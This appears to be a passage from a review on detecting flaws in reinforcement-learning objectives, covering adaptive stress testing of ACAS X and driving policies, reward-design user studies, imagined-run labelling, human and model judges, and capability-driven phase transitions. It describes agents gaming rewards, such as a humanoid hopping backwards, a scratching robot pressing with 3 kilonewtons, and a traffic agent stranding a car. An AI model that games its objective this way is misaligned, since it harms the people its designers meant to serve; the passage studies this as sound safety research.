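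Methods other than stress testing led to changes in the cost function during development. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013), published two years before the first stress-testing paper, describes nine rounds of revision over fifteen months. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in busy American airspace, compared the results with TCAS and examined hundreds of encounters individually.

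The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The first three versions issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS but more orders to climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the vertical rate ordered and the aircraft's current rate. The final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

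Raising the reversal cost corrected a weight. The added cost looks more like the repair of an omission, because the function already penalized alerts but apparently not how far they made a pilot deviate from the current path. The problem, which the team found before release, probably lay in the cost function and not in the policy, because the computer had calculated the lowest-cost instructions directly rather than learning them by trial and error. An inaccurate model of how aircraft move could still have contributed.

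Disruptive alerts are only marginally a safety quantity, however. Holland and colleagues group them under "operational suitability", separately from collision risk, although Katz and colleagues note that unnecessary alerts can cause fatigue and distrust among pilots. The objective already penalized near collisions, which the later search looked for.

This kind of revision seems to have been normal practice. Federal Aviation Administration slides from 2014 describe an automated tuning process that analysts periodically interrupt to update the objective function with their preferences. Analysts could therefore identify the need for a new term because they disliked what they saw, without any search for collisions.

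A search for near collisions would miss dangerous descents towards the ground. According to Katz and colleagues, the vertical version's table defines each situation by the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the previous instruction and the time until they lose horizontal separation. It omits height above the ground, so it cannot penalize a descent more heavily near the ground. Engineers therefore add a separate penalty for low-altitude descents when the system looks up an instruction. Without that penalty, a plane could avoid another by diving towards a hillside, and the search would record a success.

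Adaptive stress testing has since spread to other systems. Katz and colleagues list flight management, autonomous driving and large language models. They describe stress tests as a way to find weaknesses and guide improvements. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, which covers a prototype for small drones, also states that one purpose of safety validation is to inform changes during development. The review does not link stress testing to any particular change in the ACAS X reward function.

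### Searches with less guidance and with human guidance

The −d part of the search reward increases as the program gets closer to a failure. Without it, the program may never find one, because the only other reward before a failure is for likely disturbances, which rarely cause accidents. A good measure of closeness may be hard to write, so Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, wanted a search that did not need one.

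The test case was a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The go-explore method stores points it reached in earlier runs. It picks one, favouring those that look promising or that it has rarely visited, replays the actions that led there, and then explores onward with random actions. A second phase starts from the last step of a failure found in the first phase and works backwards, looking for a more likely version of that failure.

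Koren and Kochenderfer compared three methods of searching for collisions: tree search, go-explore, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. All three found collisions when given the distance to the pedestrian as a hint. Without the hint, the neural network found none, while tree search and go-explore found collisions in runs of up to 50 steps. When the researchers halved the length of each step and allowed 100 steps, only go-explore found a collision.

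Go-explore needs no measure of how close the car came to the pedestrian, but someone must still specify that hitting the pedestrian counts as a failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) define the problem by a simulator and a set of events that the user wants to find. They caution that adaptive stress testing also needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one.

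Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used human guidance instead. They labelled states in a motorway simulation as dangerous or safe and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The search controlled the eight nearest vehicles and was rewarded for passing through states that the network rated as dangerous. When the network's predictions were uncertain, the search relied more on the distance to the vehicle ahead. The labels therefore influenced the path of each run but not its starting point. A run still had to end in a collision to count as a failure.

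Du and Driggs-Campbell's search found runs with more bad driving before the crash than a search guided by distance alone. In one of two set-ups, the median share of moments that were unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, was 32%, compared with 21% for the distance-only search. The car followed others too closely and cut in front of them. Du and Driggs-Campbell describe the car's goal only as high speed without collisions, so the objective may omit following distance and the trouble the car causes other drivers. They treat the behaviour as a weakness of the driving policy and do not compare the returns of dangerous and safe runs.

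### Policy faults and omissions

In most of these experiments, the failure condition covered something the designers had already included in the objective:

| Study | What counted as a failure | Was it already in the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, racing car | Hitting a wall | Yes, with a large penalty |
| Uesato and colleagues, humanoid | Falling | Yes, with a large penalty |
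| Lee and colleagues, aircraft | Near mid-air collision | Yes, with a cost |
| Koren and Kochenderfer, crossing | Hitting the pedestrian | Not applicable: the car follows a fixed driving model |
| Du and Driggs-Campbell, motorway | Collision | Yes, as part of the stated goal |

By the attribution test, the humanoid's falls are a fault in the policy rather than the objective. Uesato and colleagues took the starting poses from runs in which a separately trained humanoid had stayed on its feet, so at least one agent could stay up from each pose. The objective rewards a high head position at every step. A fall ends the run, loses the remaining reward and brings a large penalty, so it must normally score below staying up.

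The racing car earns reward for speed along the track and receives a large penalty for a crash, so the same reasoning probably applies. Training on tracks with sharper turns made crashes about 20 times rarer without adding a term to the reward, which also suggests that the policy was at fault.

These searches therefore found many failures but no confirmed omission of a safety quantity. This doesn't show that they are poor search methods, because nobody set them up to look for omissions. It also doesn't give a detection rate for omissions, because the experiments contained no known ones.

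### Turning a search result into evidence about the objective

Suppose the scratching robot's evaluator adds a failure condition that its objective may not cover: contact force above 50 newtons, a limit invented for this example. The search returns a start from which the robot presses harder than that. So far, this shows only that the robot can do harm. To find out whether the objective is to blame, the evaluator can:

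1. Replay the start with the same seeds to confirm the harm.
2. Find a gentle run from the same start that still scratches the itch, by editing the harmful run or by training a second policy with a penalty on force.
3. Apply the attribution test to the two runs, using the original objective without the added penalty.
4. If the objective is at fault, read it to see whether force is missing, underweighted or badly measured.

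Failing to find any gentle run would be ambiguous, since the task might be impossible from that start or the second policy might have trained badly.

The comparison between ACAS X and TCAS already provides safe runs. On 28 paths, only ACAS X had a near collision, although TCAS started from the same position. An evaluator could score both runs under the ACAS X cost function, but would need to interpret the result carefully because the search chose the random events.

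Suppose the cost function assigns 10,000 to a near collision and 1 to an instruction. In some situation, waiting leads to a near collision once in 100,000 times, and an early instruction always prevents it. Waiting then has an average cost of 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1, which is less than the cost of an instruction. But the search will find the rare run in which waiting cost 10,000 and an early instruction would have cost 1. An evaluator who compares only those two outcomes will blame the policy for waiting, even though waiting was the right choice under the cost function.

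The evaluator should therefore rerun both choices many times with ordinary disturbances and compare the averages. If waiting still has the better average and the developers consider the risk unacceptable, the penalty for a near collision is too low, so the search has found a wrong weight rather than a missing term. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to change the choice.

The motorway car has the opposite problem, because a crash can hide an omission from the objective. Suppose the objective gives 1 point for each second at full speed, 0.8 points for each second behind a slower car, and −20 for a collision. Over 20 seconds, a car that cuts in immediately scores 20 points, while one that waits three seconds for a safe gap scores 3 × 0.8 + 17 = 19.4. Cutting in scores higher, and the objective has no term for the driver who has to brake.

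If the search continues the first run until the car crashes after 10 seconds, the run's return becomes 10 − 20 = −10. The crash penalty puts this far below the patient run's return, so the attribution test identifies the policy as the cause and doesn't detect the missing term. To test for the omission, the evaluator needs runs in which the car cuts in and nobody crashes. The search can find them if it counts any gap between vehicles below a set minimum as a failure and discards runs that end in a collision.

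## User studies that show designers environments where their reward may fail

To count short gaps between cars as failures, an evaluator must already have thought of them. A search doesn't need a predefined failure condition if a person watches the runs and judges them. But nobody can watch hundreds of thousands of runs, so the program has to choose which environments to show. It can choose those where several plausible versions of the designer's reward would lead to different behavior.

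He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a search of this kind. It makes the same inference as *Inverse Reward Design*, from the written weights to the true ones, but uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next test before release:

1. The designer writes weights that make the system behave well in a first environment.
2. The program draws 500 candidates for the true weights, favouring those under which that behaviour scores well compared with the alternatives.
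3. It draws 64 new environments at random and plans a run for every candidate in each of them, which makes 32,000 plans.
4. It proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain.
5. The designer watches what the current reward produces there and revises the weights. The program updates its candidates and returns to step 3.

The information gain of an environment M is

gain(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | M, w̃)]

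where w stands for the true weights and w̃ for the weights the designer would write after seeing M. H is entropy, which measures how widely the program's belief about w is spread, and E averages over the answers the designer might give. The gain is therefore the amount of uncertainty that the program expects to lose by showing M to the designer.

Suppose four candidate rewards for a merging car are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. On an empty road, all four make the car merge at once, so the designer's reaction cannot distinguish them and the information gain is zero. Behind a slow lorry, two make the car overtake and two make it wait. A clear answer from the designer eliminates two candidates and leaves 1 bit of entropy, for a gain of 1 bit. On a very crowded road, all four may make the car brake, and the gain is again zero, so the most difficult environment is not necessarily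 the most informative.

A related method, Active Inverse Reward Design, keeps the environment fixed. As *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes it, the person chooses among several candidate rewards by how well they perform in the training environment, so the comparison never includes a hazard missing from that environment, such as Alice's lava.

### Simulated designers and robotics experts

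He and Dragan tested their method on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. Environments differ only in where the other cars and the cones start. They used about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for the final evaluation, in which the other cars started within a narrower range around the merging car.

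In the first experiment, He and Dragan used a program as the designer. It had a hidden set of true weights and made slightly noisy choices over nine rounds. They compared picking the next environment by information gain, at random, and by how close the other cars and cones were. Information gain led to significantly lower regret, meaning the car lost less true reward in the evaluation environments. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a fairly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

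The second experiment involved 14 robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan scored the resulting runs on seven violation criteria, such as collisions and driving off the road. The program did not use these criteria to choose environments. The rewards designed with information gain caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour worse in the environments this method proposed than in the most crowded ones, which suggests that the method was better at exposing problems.

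Some of the proposals the experts rated most strongly as problem cases broke none of the seven criteria. In three of the examples He and Dragan present, the car narrowly avoids a collision. A search for violations would have recorded all three as successes. The examples are a selection from the highest-rated environments, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

The near misses were missing from the evaluators' criteria, but the objective did have a term for them. The reward's six features cover the same subjects as the seven criteria:

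| Feature in the reward | Violation criteria on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Difference from the target speed | Too fast; too slow |
| Steering and acceleration effort | Uncomfortable force |
| Distance from the centre of the target lane | Wrong lane |
| Closeness to other cars | Collision with a car |
| Closeness to obstacles | Collision with an obstacle |
| Distance beyond the edge of the road | Off the road |

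The car's planner searches directly for the run with the highest reward, so a near miss probably scored at least as well as a wider path, and the attribution test would place the fault in the objective. The objective already has a weight on closeness to other cars, which an expert could raise to discourage near misses. This suggests that the weight was wrong. The study shows that people can object to things an evaluator forgot to list, but it did not confirm that the objective omitted anything.

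In this set-up, the reward could leave out a safety quantity entirely. The closeness feature depends only on the cars' positions, so no weight can penalize a fast approach more than a slow one at the same distance. An expert who cared about this difference would have needed a new feature.

### When the designer adds a feature

The method can handle a feature added partway through. Suppose the designer adds closing speed, the rate at which two cars approach each other, in the third round. The rewards from the first two rounds have only six weights, so the program goes back to the runs those rewards produced, calculates the closing speed in each, and infers all seven weights from the whole history. If the cars hardly approached each other in the early runs, those runs provide almost no information about the new weight. The candidates' values for that weight then vary widely, so the search will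 tend to propose environments where cars approach each other fast.

Before the designer adds a feature for closing speed, the search does not favour environments that expose a fast approach. All 500 candidates are weighted sums of the same six features, so none gives closing speed any importance of its own. The search may still propose such an environment for other reasons, but the designer then has to notice the approach, realise that no change of weights will fix it, and name the missing feature. An omission can violate He and Dragan's assumption that some set of weights produces the desired behaviour in every environment.

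Other omissions could never show up in this simulator. The other cars keep a constant speed whatever happens, so an expert could watch all 274,000 development environments without seeing a driver brake hard to avoid the merging car.

Both of He and Dragan's experiments kept the six features fixed, so they did not measure how often designers notice a missing one. To measure that, researchers would have to leave out a feature deliberately. They could remove closeness to obstacles from the list, leave the cones on the road, and count how many designers ask for the missing feature under each way of choosing environments.

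### Designing for one environment at a time

When a new environment exposes a problem, the designer can look for weights that work in every environment so far or write weights for the new one alone. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) compared these approaches in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designing for all environments at once is frustrating because a change that corrects the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Their alternative is for the designer to write a separate reward for each environment, and for a program to treat each reward as separate evidence about one set of true weights.

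Participants in the two studies came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirty people set reward weights for moving through coloured grids, and 60 set them for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than designing for all of them together, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid study, participants rated speed and ease on a seven-point scale, giving separate design an average of 5.49 and joint design 2.35.

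In further grid experiments, the advantage of separate design was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial under either approach, and with all five, the designer had to consider every weight each time anyway. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although separate design still led to lower regret overall. Environments in which few rewards produced the right path took longer to design for but led to lower regret, because a reward that works there is more likely to be close to the true one.

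Ratner and colleagues gave participants the features and showed them the desired path, so that everyone would aim for the same behaviour. Participants in these studies therefore did not have to notice anything wrong. The results are good evidence of how much effort it takes to set weights, but they provide no evidence about finding missing terms.

Separate rewards could also help reveal a missing term, though Ratner and colleagues do not use them that way. Suppose a robot arm should stay well away from a vase full of water but may pass close to an empty one, and its objective includes only the distance to the vase. A designer will set a high weight in the room with the full vase and a low weight in the room with the empty one. The program will treat the difference as imprecision and compromise between them. A person who compared the two weights might ask what differs between the rooms.

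### Asking about states the designer never considered

A designer may leave out a penalty because the harm seems impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of someone who assumes that a robot cannot jump onto a table. In their account, users expect the robot to reach some states and avoid others, and they choose a reward that would meet those expectations in the world as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the real world violates an expectation.

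The method infers the user's expectations from the reward. Using the user's picture of the world, it lists the states that no optimal policy would visit there, which the user might want the robot to avoid, and the states that every optimal policy would visit, which the user might require. It then looks for a plan in the real world that visits every state on the second list and none on the first. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the states that stand in the way, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?"

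The table would be on the first list because the user never imagined the robot there. If the only route to the goal crosses the table, the program asks about it, even though the user has never mentioned it. The search by information gain is narrower because it looks only for disagreements about features already in the reward.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, with grids of up to 12 by 12 cells. It needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, with the most needed for a grid of 121 cells. A simplified version of *Inverse Reward Design*, which could not ask questions, violated about one to six expectations on average. The new method is guaranteed to violate none if the answers are right.

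However, no people took part. A program answered each question from the correct list of forbidden and required states, whereas a real user might not know what to say about a state they had never considered. The method also needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs and a description of states that captures the harm. If the scratching robot's states record only the position of its arm, no question can be about how hard it scratches.

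### Successors and language models

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also searches for informative environments but requires less work from the person, who only has to say which of two runs is better. The program samples different candidate weights, plans the best run for each, and searches for the environment in which comparing two runs would be most informative.

In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six questions per task with each of three methods. In one task, a robot carried coffee across a table, and in the other, it made a delivery through streets. The rewards CRED learned had a median correlation with the true reward of 0.97 in the coffee task and 0.78 in the delivery task. With randomly varied environments, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference in the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions less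 demanding.

Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as a path that avoids passing over electronics. The true reward used only features that the program already had, so there was no missing feature for participants to find. Participants saw each run as arrows drawn over the scene, which showed the path but not, for example, how far the cup tilted.

Preferences can also correct a reward without anyone naming what is missing. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the written reward and collects preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering the score of steps that appear in rejected runs, but the correction doesn't identify the missing quantity. In one test, the reward for the epidemic simulator had no term for the political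 cost of restrictions. Training on the repaired reward produced a policy that did better on the true objective than the reference policy. A program supplied the preferences using the true reward, so the test shows that the correction can work but not that people would notice the political cost.

Shi and Knox derive the list of features from the person's aims before anyone sets a weight, then use preference questions to narrow down the weights. This could prevent an omission that neither CRED nor He and Dragan's search would look for, but only if the person mentions the relevant aim at the start.

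Language models can propose test cases without being restricted to a fixed list of features. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people about the articles they like, when stealing bread is acceptable, and what makes an email address valid. In one version, GPT-4 invented edge cases for them to judge. Some of the 388 participants wrote their own instructions instead. Those who wrote instructions about articles gave their coverage of the important issues an average rating of 5.3 out of 7, which fell to 3.9 after they judged a set of test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People can be too confident that a specification is complete, and judging concrete cases can correct this.

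In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a larger experiment with no human participants, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They then looked for requests on which models disagreed, much as He and Dragan look for disagreement among candidate rewards. Five OpenAI models were supposed to follow the same published specification. All five failed to comply clearly with it on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly.

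Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. In the case closest to an omission, models answered the same request very differently and all complied, because the specification gave no basis for choosing between their answers. Three language models judged compliance, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Disagreement between the answering models also cannot reveal a gap that they all fill in the same bad way.

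Both of these studies tested written instructions rather than numerical rewards. In *RDA* (2026), a model that can interpret images analyses robots' runs and revises the reward function. On two sets of simulated tasks, robots trained with its rewards succeeded at least as often as those trained with human-designed ones, and followed the instructions more closely. But a model that judges by sight may miss the scratching robot's excessive force, as a person watching a video may.

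## Experiments that inspect the highest-reward behaviour

An evaluator can inspect the runs that score highest on the objective instead of choosing environments in which a flaw might show. Suppose a robot scratching a patient leans its weight on them in one run out of 1,000, and leaning earns two points more than any other way of scratching. An evaluator who watches the highest-scoring run is certain to see the leaning, while one who watches 20 runs at random has a 2% chance of seeing it.

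Training repeats this selection many times, which makes high-scoring behaviour common, along with any side effects the objective ignores. A harmful run with a high score is also a good candidate for the attribution test, because a safe run from the same start may well score lower. But inspecting the highest-scoring runs is more likely to find harm that raises the score than harm that doesn't. If leaning earned no extra points, the best run would be no more likely than any other to show it.

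An evaluator can get high-scoring runs by training a policy until its score stops rising, then recording what it does. This shows real behaviour, but only from the starting positions the evaluator tries, and training outside a simulator can hurt someone. The evaluator can instead compute a high-scoring run from a model of the environment, without acting in the world.

### Imagined runs

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, took the second approach. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model on a person's judgements of runs that never took place:

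1. From recorded behaviour, a program learns how runs begin and how the environment responds to actions.
2. It composes an imaginary run τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how useful the run would be to label, p(τ) is how likely the run is under the learned model, and λ sets how much realism counts.
3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their average prediction determines the reward. The program returns to step 2 until the user is satisfied.

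J takes four forms, so the user sees four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

- **Highest predicted reward:** exposes steps that the reward model wrongly rates as good.
- **Lowest predicted reward:** shows what the model treats as unsafe and supplies examples of rare dangers.
- **Greatest uncertainty:** finds steps on which the four networks disagree.
- **Greatest novelty:** finds runs unlike those the user has already labelled.

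In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square map to a goal and avoid a trap. The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations that started in the bottom-left corner and moved up and to the right until they reached the goal. It extrapolated from these and also rewarded going past the goal, further up and to the right, so the first highest-reward runs ended in the top-right corner. The user labelled those runs neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

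Reddy and colleagues then started agents from the top-right corner, with the trap in the way. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. They compared it with two methods that collected labels from real runs in the training environment, one by maximising the current reward and the other by acting at random. Neither method learned about the trap, because their runs rarely reached it from the bottom-left corner, and their agents failed 75% of the time. An evaluator who watches a trained policy only from its usual starts can likewise miss hazards that the policy rarely reaches from there.

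ReQueST's advantage depended partly on the agents starting from a different place in testing than in training. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from the original corner, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. It did better in a car-racing game with the same starts in training and testing, mostly because the other methods rarely left the road and so collected few examples of danger.

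The highest-reward runs also contributed less to these results than the corner example might suggest. On the map, removing them from the four kinds of run did not hurt performance, but removing the most uncertain runs did. In the racing game, the lowest-reward runs mattered most. The "user" was a program that labelled each step from the true reward, so these experiments did not test whether a person would notice a problem.

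Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a simulated 3D arena, and a program learned from their exploration to generate video of the arena. One contractor then drew curves over 500 generated clips to show how much reward each moment deserved. For a second round, the program made 200 more clips by maximising or minimising the predicted reward, and labelling these took two hours. In an arena with a cliff edge, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning.

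Real people can therefore judge imagined runs at a reasonable cost. But Rahtz and colleagues had told the contractors to give negative rewards near the edge, so the study does not show whether the contractors would have noticed a danger they had not been told about.

### Human ratings of trained policies

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, offers better evidence on what people notice. In a typical search in its benchmark, BIRD, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight reward functions in each of five rounds, and a policy was trained on each function. The model had no access to the reference reward, but most of the methods compared used that reward to choose which candidate to keep, so the search still moved towards whatever scored well on it.

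Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The clips covered a range of scores, not just the highest, so the ratings also show how well people can judge such runs in general. This table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

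| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies hop, swim, balance) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot scratches, feeds or washes a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

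The weak correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters were too generous, since an arm that reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose looks successful. Inspection failed there because the raters often could not tell from the camera distance whether the tool touched its target, which the score measured. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher than the score. The reward favours bodies that stay upright and move forward, but inspection revealed that the score ignored whether the movement looked like walking or crawling, and the raters thought it did not.

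These correlations are imprecise. For Assistax, which has only five tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The two raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83) on the clips they both rated, so one person may object to a strange run when another does not.

### Strange walks with high scores

Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved. The raters gave almost every HumanoidBench clip the lowest possible naturalness score, so this does not show that high scores go with unnatural movement. The low-scoring robots may have looked strange only because they had not learned the task. The 9 high-scoring policies are more informative because they were close to success as measured by the reference reward.

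Reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, so the training could have been at fault. To check, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the high scores did not depend on a quirk of the learning algorithm.

This is good evidence that the reward can't distinguish walking from some very different behaviour, but to complete the attribution test, the evaluator would also need to score a normal walk from the same start. If that walk earned 95% of the reward, for example, walking would still score higher under the objective, and the trained policies would have fallen short of it.

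The two scripted policies may also expose different faults. The paper describes the walking reward as a combination of posture, forward speed and low effort. None of these obviously depends on which way the robot faces, so hopping backwards seems to result from an omission, which could matter for safety if the robot's cameras point forwards. Rocking in place is harder to explain as an omission, because the reward includes forward speed. The policy may instead exploit a loophole in how the simulator measures speed.

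Some non-humanoids also succeeded in unnatural ways. Across the benchmarks, the raters judged the task largely complete in 75 clips and found the behaviour unnatural in 11 of those.

### The scratching robot's reward

The robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons comes from the same study. Its high score did not show whether the reference reward omits excessive force or underweights it, but the formula does. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, give the reward for scratching at each step as

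4 × (v/0.1)e^(−v/0.1) × (f/3)e^(−f/3)

where v is the speed of the tool in metres per second and f is the contact force in newtons. The robot earns this only when the tool is close to the itch. A separate term gives it up to 1 point per step for being near the target.

The scratching reward is highest at 0.1 metres per second and 3 newtons, where it is 0.54. At the same speed, it falls to 0.0007 at 30 newtons and practically zero at 3,000 newtons, but it is never negative. The objective therefore uses force only as a sign of good scratching, and has no term for injury. Giving the scratching reward a larger weight wouldn't fix this, because 30 newtons and 3,000 newtons would still earn almost the same reward. The designer would have to add a penalty that keeps growing with force.

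A run lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot can earn at most about 1,540 points from these two terms. A robot that applies 3,000 newtons for one step loses at most 0.54 points, or less than 0.04% of the maximum. A robot that holds its tool on the itch and never scratches still earns 65% of the maximum.

Judging by the published formula, this is the closest case to a real omission in these experiments. However, a strict reading of the attribution test would attribute the injury to the policy, because an otherwise identical run with a gentle touch at that moment would score 0.04% higher. In practice, a difference that small gives the policy almost no incentive during training to avoid the injury. The robot also learned from a machine-written reward rather than directly from the reference reward, so an evaluator would have to test the machine-written one separately. The shipped code may also differ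 in detail from the published formula, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions an additional penalty for control effort.

### Logging what the camera cannot show

The robot scored badly on a second Assistax reward, which represents the patient's preferences. By default, the force component of this reward is highest between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and falls towards zero outside that range. It has no penalty for extreme force either, so one hard press would barely have changed the total. The poor score therefore suggests that the robot spent much of the run at the wrong force or speed. This gave the researchers a reason to look more closely, but they needed a force reading to find the 3 kilonewtons.

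According to Hinckeldey and colleagues, the simulator already calculates the contact force between tool and patient and supplies it to the robot as an input. An evaluator can save the highest value from each run with almost no extra work. Visual inspection can reveal omissions that lead to visible behaviour, such as a robot hopping backwards, but evaluators need to measure force, heat and electrical load.

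An evaluator could find excessive force without suspecting it beforehand. They could record every physical quantity the simulator calculates and rank the quantities by how far their values in the best-scoring runs fall outside the range in ordinary runs. If ordinary scratching involves about 3 newtons, a force a thousand times higher will rank near the top. A person still has to decide which unusual values are dangerous, since a high-scoring robot may also be unusually fast or precise.

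A log can contain only what the simulator represents. Assistax models the patient as a set of rigid shapes, which makes it fast but leaves out soft tissue, so its logs can't include bruising. Rigid contact may also make brief spikes in force larger than they would be on a real arm.

*Assistive Gym* (2019), the simulator that inspired Assistax, combined the reward for success with penalties for ignoring the person's preferences, including one for applying force away from where the person needed help. Someone who compared the two simulators could have questioned Assistax's scratching reward without watching any runs.

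### Using models as judges

People cannot watch every run, so many researchers use a model that can interpret images instead. In BIRD, the judge was Claude Opus 5, which received 20 frames spread evenly over a run. In a 1,000-step run, the frames are about 50 steps apart, so an event that lasts five steps has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one of them.

Some of the judge's errors occurred because the camera angle hid the outcome of the task in the clips it scored. The researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips, and then re-rendered them from better angles. They also found mistakes in some of the task descriptions. A model given a bad view may still return a confident-looking score, and an automated search will use that score.

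The judge's ratings also differed most from the benchmark score on high-scoring policies, by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. On low-scoring policies, the judge matched the benchmark as well as the human raters did. This is a bad sign for using a model to inspect the highest-reward behaviour. But a gap between rating and score is not always an error, since a judge should rate a backwards hop lower than the benchmark does.

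Other tests compare models' answers with recorded outcomes. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) gave 13 models 2,197 recorded attempts by robots and asked whether each had succeeded. The best model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Models did well when they could judge the result from how an object moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on physical contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to predict success. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised the best model's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

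*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) also found low accuracy when models classified the outcomes of robots' runs, with a best result of about 63%. But these models often mistook successes for failed grasps, so an evaluator can't correct for a judge's bias by assuming the judge is always too lenient.

A specialised judge can do much better on familiar material. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a judge that takes ten frames and, where available, final images from extra cameras. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by one model of robot. This result may not carry over to other robots, because the failure detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested did worse than most general-purpose models across their 14 sources.

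All three tests measure whether the robot succeeded, and even a perfect measure of success would not protect the patient, because a robot can scratch the itch and still injure the arm. Detecting harm requires asking the judge a separate question about it and providing the force readings as well as the pictures. One of the new methods in BIRD does give its judge numerical data about the robot's state.

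### Sudden changes in stronger agents

The highest-scoring run that an evaluator can find depends on how capable the agent is. Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with nine flawed objectives covering traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. On five of the nine, more capable agents earned lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, which they call a phase transition.

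In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short journeys, but the objective measured only average speed. Small models let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck. An evaluator who inspected only the small models would have missed this failure.

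Besides size, the agent's degree of control also mattered. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the measured reward stayed about the same, so someone who watched only the measured reward would not have noticed the drop.

Gradual improvement in a robot's balance can cause an abrupt change in its behaviour. Suppose a gentle scratch earns 10 points, while leaning on the patient earns 12 if the robot keeps its balance and 3 if it slips. If the robot keeps its balance 10% of the time, leaning earns an average of 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.9 points, so the robot scratches gently. At 70%, leaning averages 9.3 points and the robot still scratches gently. At 80%, leaning averages 10.2 points and the robot starts to lean. The switch comes at about 78%, and the robot's earlier behaviour may give no sign of it.

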